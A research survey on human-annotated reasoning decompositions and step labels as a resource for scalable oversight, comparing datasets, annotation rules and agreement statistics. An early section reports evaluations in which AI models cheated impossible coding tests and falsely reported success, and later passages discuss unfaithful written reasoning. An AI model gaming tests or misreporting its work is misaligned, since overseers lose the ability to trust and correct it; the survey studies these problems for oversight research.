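# Human-annotated reasoning decompositions as a resource for scalable oversight

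## What these annotations are and what oversight asks of them

A human-annotated reasoning decomposition is a person's record of the steps that lead from a question to its answer. Some annotators write the steps themselves, breaking a question into smaller ones that, answered in order, lead to the answer. Others mark each step of an AI model's reasoning as right or wrong. Researchers use both kinds of record to train and test language models on problems that take several steps. Some also hope to use them for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. A person who cannot tell whether a long answer is right may still be able to tell whether one step is right, or which smaller questions need answering first. But people may not do this consistently or correctly enough for oversight methods to rely on it.

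### Why the final answer is not enough

Training a machine learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort these signals by source. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are what they call "beyond human scale", because no single person can do them or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine has done them. The outcome may eventually show how well the machine did, but waiting for it can be slow. In their example of designing a public transit system, each new data point would take ten years.

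Developers without a good signal usually settle for a measurable stand-in, such as user-reported satisfaction, and training hard on it can raise the ratings without improving what they were supposed to track. Human approval is itself such a stand-in. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point about research done by AI in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are where review is weakest. They cite developers' own 2026 evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but the worry is that they could not do so in harder work.

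Bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer, even on problems where anyone can check the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the model must find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave the correct answer, 12, after writing that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". The researchers chose this example for its bad reasoning, but they also had human raters check solutions with correct final answers. The raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model, compared with 11.4% of those from a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two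 models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), so a supervisor looking only at answers would have thought them about equally good.

Those percentages depend heavily on whether one or both raters must see an error for it to count. The answer-trained model's figure is 7.9% if both must see it and 31.7% if one is enough. The imitating model's figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two models' ranges overlap.

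### From amplification to supervised steps

As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard tasks out of answers to easier ones. A person who receives a question too hard to answer directly asks a series of subquestions. Copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines the subanswers. The person and the copies together should do at least slightly better than one copy alone, so the model trains on their combined answers. At first the model's answers are random and don't help the person. Once it has learned to copy the simple answers the person can give alone, the person can combine those into slightly harder ones, and the range of questions widens from there. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers, and it generates most of the training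 data.

For the transit system, Christiano and colleagues sketch the decomposition several levels down. They divide the question of which of two designs is better into questions about usefulness, cost and risk. They then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and maintenance into a list of cost categories and a search for comparable projects. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that the model learns these from the person along with everything else.

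So the scheme needs people who can decompose questions well. In the 2018 experiments, all five tasks were algorithmic and a hand-written program, not a person, decomposed them. To apply a permutation 2k times, for example, the program split the task into applying it k times and then k times again. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. This is some evidence that a model can learn from relatively few decompositions when they are good, but Christiano and colleagues say the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They add that the finished model need not work the way the person did. Training keeps only the question and the answer, not the decomposition, so the model may end up treating the problem as a whole.

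Ought, a research organisation, studied the human half of the problem as factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy may in turn use 100 copies of its own, and so on. The thought experiment asks what such a tree of people could work out and what would stay out of reach. The approach is of practical interest because people who deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts leave a record of each action, which a model can learn to imitate.

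*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for Ought in 2022, turned this into a general position. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end on final results, whereas a process-based system consists of steps that people understand, each supervised directly. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for building AI in the same way. First, outcome data are hard or impossible to get for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much of research. Second, a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measures that do exist.

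They concede that end-to-end training displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and that nobody knows how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks. Their case also depends on somebody solving what they call the fundamental problem, which is to reduce the long task to short tasks that make sense independently.

Uesato and colleagues applied the distinction to training language models. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, while process supervision uses judgements of the steps. They generally prefer outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure exists and process supervision elsewhere, but process supervision requires people to understand the steps. Software can optimise a chip layout for power and area without anyone understanding why the layout works, whereas a person judging each design decision would have to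 be an expert in chip design. However, process supervision removes one incentive to corrupt the feedback. Training an assistant on users' overall satisfaction can favour actions that nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action as it is taken, a later shift in their preferences does not increase the reward for the earlier action.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI also argue that judging steps gives more information than judging answers. On hard problems most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking the answer wrong adds little, while judging the steps shows where the error is. They also note that when nobody can easily check the final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Scalable oversight is concerned with similar situations,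 although their experiments, like those at DeepMind, were on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues think mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step there usually spoils the answer, so supervising answers and supervising steps encourage similar behaviour. In other domains, bad conduct may help a system get a high rating.

### Two kinds of data on one question

Both lines of work need people to specify intermediate targets between the question and the answer. An intermediate target is any step, sub-answer or judgement of a step that researchers train a model's reasoning on or compare it with. People supply these targets in two forms.

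A written decomposition is one that a person composes, usually before any model has attempted the question. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected them for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose wording does not give away the steps. The title is one of the questions, and a decomposition of it might run:

1. When did Aristotle live?
2. When did the first laptop appear?
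3. Was Aristotle still alive at the date in 2?

In their definition, a decomposition of a question q is a sequence of steps ⟨s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ⁿ⁾⟩, each a single-step question. A step may refer to the answer of an earlier one, and the last step returns the answer to q. In this example, the two questions about dates require looking something up, and the comparison is a logical operation on their answers.

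An annotator might break "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" into "What items did Aristotle use?" and "Is a laptop among them?" The logic is sound, but Geva and colleagues rule this decomposition out because nobody could answer the first question from Wikipedia, their source of evidence. They also grant that a question can have many valid strategies, each with many wordings. People also differ in granularity, the amount of work they put into one step. One annotator might ask separately for Aristotle's birth and death, while another might ask only "Did Aristotle live before laptops existed?" Many datasets nonetheless store a single decomposition, the gold decomposition, and treat it as the right one, even though a model that departs from it may not have made a mistake.

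A step label is a person's judgement of one step in a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model answers the Aristotle question in four sentences, and an annotator goes through them.

| Step in the model's answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Aristotle was a Greek philosopher who died in 322 BC. | correct |
| The first laptops went on sale in the early 1980s. | correct |
| That is a gap of about 1,660 years. | incorrect |
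| So Aristotle could not have used a laptop. | depends on the scheme |

The gap is actually about 2,300 years; the model subtracted where it should have added. The sentence about the gap is the first error, the earliest step that an annotator marks as wrong. Conventions differ on how to label the steps after it. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether the steps *so far* are correct, so the true conclusion would count as incorrect. In PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, annotation mostly stops at the first error, so the conclusion would have no label. An outcome check would have passed the whole answer because its conclusion is true.

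Two people can write different decompositions and both be right, but if they label the same sentence differently, at least one is wrong unless the instructions are loose enough to allow either label. Comparing labels therefore mostly requires counting, whereas comparing decompositions requires someone to decide first when two of them are equivalent.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which annotators give the same label. It overstates how reliable the labels are because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that chance agreement is higher when there are few labels to choose from or when one label is much more common than the rest. Both conditions tend to hold for step labels, since there are only two or three of them and most steps that a competent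 model writes are fine.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is raw agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the most that could be achieved beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

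Two annotators label the same 100 steps, and each marks 90 of them correct. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Aₑ = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 steps, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. These numbers imply that both passed 85 steps, both rejected 5, and they split on the other 10. They therefore agreed on only 5 of the 15 steps that at least one of them marked wrong. The annotations are meant to find wrong steps, so kappa is a better measure of agreement here than the raw 90%, which sounds excellent.

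The same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if each annotator had marked half the steps as correct. If both annotators' labels were split 95% to 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, so raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Computational linguists have often used a kappa of 0.67 as a minimum, though Artstein and Poesio report a long-running debate over what level is acceptable.

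Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 judgements, 14 are 0s and 6 are 1s. For two annotators and two labels, alpha reduces to 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6), where 4 is the number of items they disagree on. Alpha is 0.095, barely above chance, even though raw agreement is 60%. On the 100 steps above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

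Alpha is more useful when the data are messier. It takes any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. This weighting suits judgements about where the first error lies, since annotators who choose steps 4 and 5 disagree less than annotators who choose steps 4 and 9. However, an alpha value is hard to interpret without knowing how its author measured the distance between labels. In a larger example from Krippendorff, with four observers and several missing values, alpha is 0.743 when every mismatch counts equally and 0.849 when near misses count for less.

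### Four tests

Oversight can rely on intermediate targets only if they meet four criteria, and meeting one does not imply meeting the others.

If another qualified annotator would not produce an equivalent result, the target partly reflects who did the task, and a model trained on it learns that person's habits. Kappa and alpha measure agreement between annotators directly for step labels, but for written decompositions they can do so only after someone has defined "equivalent".

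Annotators can agree on steps or labels that are wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio warn, two observers of an event may share a prejudice. Two annotators who miscount the years from BC to AD, for example, would agree perfectly on the incorrect figure of 1,660 years. Catching such an error requires a standard outside the annotators, such as a proof, a source document or a better-informed judge.

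The written steps may not be the ones the model relied on. Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that ancient Greeks did not own computers, answered "no" on that basis, and added the dates because answers of this kind usually include them. Labels on the dates could then be accurate without describing anything that led to the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced a model's answer, and Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activations, regardless of what is written. Faithfulness may not matter much to someone who only wants better answers, but a supervisor who reads the steps to find out what a system is doing depends on it.

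It is unclear whether people can still supply these annotations when the work exceeds their ability. Anyone can look up Aristotle's dates, but scalable oversight concerns work that the annotator could not do or check as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues note that current protocols, including iterated amplification, assume that a single person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. In research, they expect experts to disagree on some subtasks, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Decomposition would still help as long as each part were easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider how far that holds an open question. Recombining the parts is also difficult. Ten papers may each offer evidence that a model is safe while all relying on the same unproven assumption. A supervisor who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even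 if every judgement on every paper was sound.

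## How people are asked to write decompositions

Researchers who build datasets of written decompositions decide in advance what the writer sees, which words and steps they will accept, and who checks the result. These rules settle many of the writer's choices about which route to take, how small to make each step, and how to word it. A claim that most of a dataset's decompositions are correct is hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

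### Splitting what the question already says

In an early project, annotators marked the parts of a question instead of writing steps. For *Annotating Question Decomposition on Complex Medical Questions*, Roberts, Masterton and colleagues (2014) collected 1,467 requests that the public had sent to an information centre on genetic and rare diseases. One person with Ménétrier disease asked about its symptoms, causes, prognosis, genetic association and treatment. An annotator marks that list, which then yields five questions. Annotators leave a sentence whole if splitting it would change its meaning, as with "Are males or females worse affected?"

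Two people from a team of three (a computer scientist, a medical librarian and a doctor) annotated each request and then settled their differences, most of which arose because one of them had missed something. While settling them, Roberts and colleagues also found items that both annotators had missed. The task involves little reasoning, since the five questions about Ménétrier disease don't depend on one another.

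Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, had crowdworkers decompose questions about databases, images and texts from ten existing datasets. The crowdworkers wrote their steps in Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), a format the researchers modelled on database query languages. Each step starts with "Return", performs one operation, and can refer to the result of an earlier step by its number.

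There are thirteen operators. *Select* finds a set of things, *project* looks up something related to them, and *filter* keeps those that meet a condition. *Aggregate* counts or otherwise summarises a set, while *group* does so separately for each member of another set. *Superlative* finds the item with the highest or lowest value, and *comparative* keeps the items that meet a numerical condition. *Union*, *intersection* and *discard* combine sets or subtract one from another. The other three are *sort*, *boolean* for yes/no questions, and *arithmetic*.

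One question in BREAK is which keyword appears in the most papers. Suppose the database has three papers. Paper A has the keywords "parsing" and "translation", B has only "parsing", and C has "parsing" and "speech".

| Step | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Return papers | select | A, B, C |
| 2. Return keywords of #1 | project | parsing, translation, speech |
| 3. Return the number of #1 for each #2 | group | 3, 1, 1 |
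| 4. Return #2 where #3 is highest | superlative | parsing |

The third step is the least obvious. Formally, *group* takes a summary operation agg, a set of values Sₒ and a set of keys Sₑ:

group(agg, Sₒ, Sₑ) = { agg(V(e)) : e ∈ Sₑ }

V(e) is the part of Sₒ linked to the key e. Here the keys are keywords, the values are papers, and agg counts, so the step returns the number of papers for each keyword. *Superlative* then returns the keyword with the largest count. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) summarizes a question's logic using only its sequence of operators (select, project, group, superlative).

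Workers could use only words from the question, their inflected forms, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. They saw the question but not the database, image or text that held the answer. To qualify, they had to decompose ten questions that together covered all the operators. The 64 people who got at least eight right wrote the dataset's 83,978 decompositions. They earned $0.40 for each, or about $12 an hour at two minutes per question. Experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions during collection, and workers could continue only if they consistently got at least 90% right.

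The experts who prepared the guidelines then judged a random sample of 500 decompositions. They found 93.8% correct and split as finely as the format requires, and another 3.6% correct but too coarse, for a total of 97.4% correct. A typical coarse step picked out "the biggest" sphere in a picture without an earlier step that returned each sphere's size. One wrong decomposition was for a question about institutions that were private and founded after 1990. The worker had merged the two sets, so an institution that met either condition was included.

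This is good evidence that non-experts can learn the format and write logically sound decompositions, at least once the weaker workers are gone. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could carry out the steps. The experts compared each decomposition with its question, and QDMR assumes an idealised database containing everything the question mentions. Under that assumption, asking for everything Aristotle used is a legitimate step, although no such list exists.

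The closed vocabulary makes the wording regular enough for software to read. Wolfson and colleagues' program translated 99.5% of the standard decompositions into formal operations, and 93.1% of a sample of 350 translations were entirely accurate. But the vocabulary also limits BREAK to questions that state the steps needed to answer them. A worker given "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" could not have written "When did Aristotle live?", because the word "live" isn't in the question.

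The designers also set different step sizes for different material. Of the 83,978 decompositions, 23,828 are "high-level" decompositions of questions about texts, in which a single step may merge several operators. For example, one step finds the actress who played a named character on a named sitcom, where the standard format would need one selection and two filters. Long phrases in these questions often match long phrases in the source text, and a reading model that handles the pieces one by one has more chances to go wrong. Nearly 60% of the high-level decompositions have only one or two steps, compared with 11% of the standard ones. Step size therefore depended on what the software could handle, and a person might find a different size easier to check.

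### Steps that the question leaves out

For StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues dropped the limit on vocabulary because most of its questions don't mention the steps needed to answer them. One question is whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. The steps in its decomposition are to find out what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature the material melts, and whether a microwave can get that hot. The question doesn't mention a material or a temperature.

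Three groups of crowdworkers produced each example. A question writer received a Wikipedia term, such as "silk", and a required answer, yes or no. The writer composed a question with that answer and listed the facts needed to reach it. One of 19 decomposers then saw the question, the answer and the facts, and wrote the steps for reaching the answer. Other workers searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. Each example cost $4, or roughly $11,000 for the dataset's 2,780 questions.

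Some decomposers wrote steps whose answers nobody could look up, such as a list of Aristotle's possessions. The question writer's facts were meant to point decomposers to a workable strategy. For each step, decomposers also had to name a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer, though they did not have to read it. Software checked that every step except the last fed into a later one and that the steps did not form a loop.

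Experts reviewed 100 of the decompositions and found no logical flaws. They judged that 83 used a valid strategy and that the other 17 only followed the question's wording, mostly because the question already stated its steps. The search for evidence tested whether the steps were feasible. For 88.3% of the questions, every step had evidence from at least one worker. When other workers answered the steps using only the matched paragraphs, they reached the correct final answer in 82 of 100 attempts.

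The experts also asked whether each decomposition looked like the reasoning of someone who did not yet know the answer. They thought that 89 did, while 11 might depend on the answer. This limitation is more serious for oversight than 11 cases would imply, because all the decomposers had the answer and the writer's facts, and a supervisor facing a hard question would have neither. The decomposers' task was closer to setting out a known solution than to planning an investigation. Having the same facts also made them more likely to take the same route, so agreement between them is less informative than it seems.

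Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, had annotators build proofs of answers they already knew. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, covers 1,840 grade-school science questions. The steps are statements rather than questions. For example, an annotator combines the facts that a mirror is a kind of reflective object and that a reflective object reflects light to conclude that a mirror reflects light. That conclusion can serve as a premise for the next step, and the tree continues until it reaches a statement that combines the question with its answer.

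The researchers trained three graduate and undergraduate students as annotators. For each question, the annotators saw a pool of facts that a retrieval program had ranked as relevant. They first sorted the facts they expected to use into categories, then dragged them into a tree from the bottom up and wrote the intermediate conclusions. They could add a fact if the pool lacked one they needed. Each conclusion had to be something a person would typically infer from the statements beneath it, and each step could contain only one inference. The tree was also supposed to include all the knowledge a young child would need to answer the question.

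A different annotator then reviewed each step and suggested edits. The whole process took about 20 minutes per question, ten times as long as a decomposition in BREAK, and around 600 paid hours in total. The average tree has only 3.2 steps. The extra time went into making every inference explicit, as someone checking the reasoning line by line would want. But the pool of facts still guided the annotators, so two people who start from the same ranked list are likely to build similar trees, and a fact the program ranks too low may not occur to either of them.

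### Choosing the steps first

Trivedi et al. (2021), in *MuSiQue*, reversed the order of work by building the decomposition before the question. They took single-step questions from five existing datasets, each with a known answer and a paragraph that contains it. A program linked two questions whenever the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. In one chain, the questions are where Billy Giles died (Belfast), which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound). A crowdworker then wrote the long question, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"

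The designers built the questions this way so that every step was needed. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If it works through all k steps, it reaches the correct answer with probability at most pᵏ. But if the wording of the last step gives the answer away, the model can skip the rest and succeed with some probability r, however many steps there are. With p = 0.8, working through four steps succeeds at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time is more likely to succeed. The designers therefore wanted r to be lower than pᵏ.

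They tested each link by deleting the earlier answer from the later question and checking whether a trained model M could still answer it. Their full condition has two parts, where aᵢ is the answer to step qᵢ and C is the text supplied with the question:

- M(qᵢ with aⱼ deleted; C) ≠ aᵢ for every link from qⱼ to qᵢ
- M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step qᵢ

The first part of the test rules out steps that don't need the previous step, and the second rules out steps that the model can answer from memory. In practice, Trivedi and colleagues used approximate versions of both parts with score thresholds, and only 26.5% of the candidate follow-up questions passed. The result depends on which model does the testing. When they repeated the test on the validation set with models trained on the finished data, about a fifth of the follow-up questions failed.

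A hundred people tried out for the writing task and 17 qualified. The qualified writers saw the chain of questions with its paragraphs and first checked whether the linked names referred to the same thing, which ruled out about 8% of the pairs. They then wrote a single question that used every step and had the same answer as the last question in the chain. They earned 25 cents for a two-step question, 40 for three steps and 60 for four. The 24,814 questions cost about $11,000.

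The decompositions in MuSiQue are correct by construction if the source questions and the links are sound, but nobody produced them by breaking down a question. Someone starting from the question about Billy Giles would probably go straight from Belfast to the pound, without first establishing that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. To check quality, Trivedi and colleagues had people answer 125 of the finished questions. The most common of three people's answers scored 78.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the stored answer. Because this tested only whole questions, it doesn't show whether people would have chosen the same steps.

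Many of the steps aren't written as questions. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) counts 2,304 database fragments, such as "Green ≫ performer", among the 6,404 steps in MuSiQue's development set. The same study had an AI model judge whether a search had found enough to answer each step. When the search results included the paragraph that MuSiQue stores for a step, the model judged the step answerable only 81.7% of the time. The model's own errors may explain some of this shortfall, but the shortfall suggests that faults in the source datasets carried over into the steps.

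### Giving each step to a different person

In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) returned to QDMR for questions that would take one person far too long to answer. One is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it takes 16 steps and evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages, because someone has to look up every party.

Twenty-four crowdworkers wrote the questions for $0.90 per question, each with a particular kind of person in mind, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. Four expert crowdworkers who already knew QDMR wrote the decompositions for $0.50 per decomposition. The researchers reviewed every decomposition and corrected 14%, mainly for syntax errors or steps that could not be answered from Wikipedia. That is far more than the 2.6% that experts judged wrong in BREAK, even though these workers were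 more experienced than BREAK's. The questions were harder, but the review was also stricter, because a step could now fail if Wikipedia did not contain its answer.

A program then carries out each decomposition, inserting workers' answers to one step into the next. If the first step returns 40 countries, a next step about the parties in each country becomes 40 questions. The program does the counting, comparing and averaging itself, using 31 operators instead of BREAK's 13. Of the 1,851 questions the crowdworkers wrote, 1,315 passed validation, and the program expanded them into 90,773 smaller questions. Ten workers answered these for $0.20 per question, or $0.50 if the answer was a list.

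At those rates, the decompositions cost less than $1,000, while answering every small question once would cost about $21,000. But the decompositions determine which small questions everyone else works on. The average question expands into 66.5 small ones, so one badly chosen step could send workers to look up dozens of facts that are correct but irrelevant.

Of the five datasets, MoNaCo comes closest to Ought's factored cognition, but its small tasks were not fully independent, because workers also saw the original question in case the small one was ambiguous. Wolfson and colleagues evidently did not want to rely on the small questions making sense alone, even for encyclopedia lookups.

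### Choices that the rules remove

| Dataset and size | Who writes the steps | What they see | Main restriction | Who checks | Pay or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK, 83,978 | 64 crowdworkers | question | 13 operators, closed vocabulary | experts judge 500: 97.4% correct | $0.40 each |
| StrategyQA, 2,780 | 19 crowdworkers | question, answer, writer's facts | a Wikipedia page for each step | experts judge 100: no logical flaws | $4 per full example |
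| EntailmentBank, 1,840 | 3 trained students | question, answer, pool of facts | one inference per step | a second annotator reviews each step | 20 minutes each |
| MuSiQue, 24,814 | a program links existing questions | does not apply | every step must be needed | 17 crowdworkers confirm the links | $0.25 to $0.60 each |
| MoNaCo, 1,315 | 4 expert crowdworkers | question | 31 operators, each answer on one page | researchers review all and correct 14% | $0.50 each |

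Each restriction is useful, but most also remove a way in which two annotators might have differed. BREAK's vocabulary leaves little room for different wordings, and its operators largely determine how finely a question is split. The facts in StrategyQA suggest a route to the answer. MoNaCo requires the answer to each small question to be on a single Wikipedia page. Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that how finely a question can be split depends on the source of information. With a differently organised encyclopedia, the same question would need different steps.

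This kind of consistency makes it easier to train a model or run the steps automatically. But it is poor evidence that people left to themselves would break up a question in the same way. A supervisor working on an unfamiliar problem will often have no format, pool of facts or encyclopedia to narrow the options.

A dataset that stores a single gold decomposition also leaves out other valid choices. Dalvi and colleagues score a model's proof against one stored tree, allowing only for reordering. In their hardest setting, they removed sentences resembling the gold ones from the source material, so that a model would be less likely to find another valid proof. In the easiest setting, about 36% of a model's attempts passed the comparison with the gold trees, but people who rated a sample of 50 accepted 58%. Many of the attempts marked wrong were valid proofs with a different structure.

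Some recent benchmarks state that they keep only one of several possible paths. For *HippoCamp* (2026), a set of questions about the files on a person's computer, annotators record the shortest plausible path to the answer. Reviewers check that the path is sufficient but don't try to list the alternatives. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026), which deals with streaming video, keeps a question only if its reviewers agree on a single set of evidence. Because it drops the other questions, readers can't tell from the remaining data how often reviewers disagreed.

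Annotators also increasingly start from a machine's draft. In *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), three people judged machine-generated sub-questions instead of writing their own. If any of them considered fewer than 60% of the sub-questions valid, the whole decomposition was discarded, which left 570 questions with 3,402 sub-questions. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro split sentences into separate facts and two annotators corrected the result. The corrections took 36 seconds per sentence on average, and reaching a consensus took another 48.

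Drafts save annotators a great deal of writing, but an annotator who accepts a sub-question as valid might never have thought of asking it, and may not notice that a better one is missing. Two annotators correcting the same draft also have less to disagree about than two starting from scratch. If the purpose is to check models against human judgement, starting from a model's draft makes that judgement less independent and therefore less useful.

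## Where two people's decompositions differ

Two people who decompose the same question can differ in wording, step order, granularity, tree structure (how they group facts into inferences) and strategy (the route they take to the answer). Decompositions of the question about Aristotle's laptop could differ in all five ways.

| Difference | One person | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | When did Aristotle live? | What are the dates of Aristotle's life? |
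| Order | looks up Aristotle first | looks up the laptop first |
| Granularity | asks once about his lifetime | asks separately about his birth and his death |
| Tree structure | concludes "no" directly from the two dates and the rule that nobody uses things invented after they die | first concludes that the laptop came after his death, then applies the rule |
| Strategy | compares the dates | asks whether ancient Greece had electricity |

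A supervisor can usually ignore differences in wording and order, as long as the meaning stays the same. Granularity affects checking because a coarse step contains more work that could be wrong, and labeling it "incorrect" doesn't show which part failed. Tree structure determines which intermediate conclusions the supervisor sees. Strategy matters most, since it determines which facts the answer depends on. If one person compares dates and another asks about electricity, a mistake about the date of the first laptop affects only the first decomposition. A supervisor who has both decompositions can therefore use one to check the other, but the difference causes errors when a developer stores only one and scores models against it.

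### Scoring two versions of one question

Wolfson and colleagues illustrate wording, order and granularity with a request from BREAK: "Show me all the flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday."

| Five steps | Three steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Return flights | 1. Return flights from Atlanta to Baltimore |
| 2. Return #1 from Atlanta | 2. Return #1 on any airline |
| 3. Return #2 to Baltimore | 3. Return #2 on Thursday |
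| 4. Return #3 on Thursday | |
| 5. Return #4 from any airline | |

Both versions return the same flights. The shorter one merges the first three steps, swaps the last two, and has "on any airline" where the longer one has "from any airline".

The crudest way to compare them is exact match, which is 1 if two decompositions are identical and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

SARI, a measure from research on text simplification, compares how each decomposition edits the question. It collects the runs of one to four words that each version adds, keeps or deletes, scores the overlap for each kind of edit, and averages the three scores. The two flight decompositions get partial credit because both keep words such as "flights" and "Thursday". But the shorter one keeps "from Atlanta to Baltimore" in one piece while the longer one divides it between two steps, so the difference in granularity lowers the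 score. The scale is also hard to interpret, because a program that copied each question unchanged averaged 0.431 out of 1 on BREAK's standard decompositions.

Graph edit distance uses the structure of the decomposition. Each step is a node, and each reference to an earlier step is an edge. The distance is the cost of the cheapest set of edits that turns one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph:

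GED = (cost of cheapest edits) / max(|G₁|, |G₂|)

Adding or deleting a node or an edge adds 1 to the edit distance. Replacing step u with step v adds 1 − Align(u, v), where Align is the share of their words that match. The five-step version has five nodes and four edges, and the three-step version has three nodes and two edges. Turning the first into the second requires deleting two nodes and two edges, which adds 4 before any differences in wording are counted. Dividing by the nine nodes and edges of the larger graph gives 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match. A correct decomposition of this question would therefore score worse than the average output of the best model that Wolfson and colleagues trained to write decompositions, which was 0.32. In a sample of that model's decompositions, 46% were wrong.

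Wolfson and colleagues also tried a variant that can merge or split nodes, which suits cases like this one. Its computing time can grow exponentially with graph size, so they applied it only to graphs of up to five nodes. This excludes the longest decompositions, where people can differ most.

They then read 100 of the model's decompositions themselves. Among the standard ones, 24% were identical to the gold decomposition and another 30% were equivalent to it. Among the high-level ones, which allow coarser steps, the figures were 8% and 46%. The model was right 54% of the time on both kinds, but exact match would have found fewer than half of the correct standard decompositions and about one in seven of the correct high-level ones. For example, when a question asks how many objects in a picture are not cylinders, the gold decomposition removes the cylinders and counts what is left, while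 the model counted all the objects, counted the cylinders and subtracted.

Text measures can also score two different questions as nearly identical. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, give the example "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" Removing "all" changes the question, yet the two versions score 0.99 on BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the words in each text, and 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which is based on shared sequences of words. Chen and colleagues found the automatic measures too unreliable for comparing questions, so they compared them by hand.

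### Whether people take the same route

To test agreement on strategy, Geva and colleagues had two different workers decompose each of 50 StrategyQA questions. In 44 pairs, both workers followed the same reasoning path. In five pairs the paths differed, and in the remaining pair one worker had only followed the question's wording. The last step gave the same answer in all 50 pairs, but the workers already had that answer and the question writer's facts. Because the sample is small, 44 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

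The workers would probably have agreed on most strategies without the writer's facts. In the same paper, experts answered 100 of the questions using Wikipedia and explained their answers. They were right 87% of the time, and their explanations matched the stored strategy 86% of the time. They could reveal the stored decomposition, and reported using it for 14 of the questions. Even if all 14 of those explanations matched, so did 72 of the other 86, or 84%.

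However, the experts were the dataset's authors, who had regularly reviewed the workers' annotations and knew what kind of strategy to expect. The questions are also short, with about three steps each and definite answers that are mostly in Wikipedia. For a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, it is not surprising that most people think of comparing dates.

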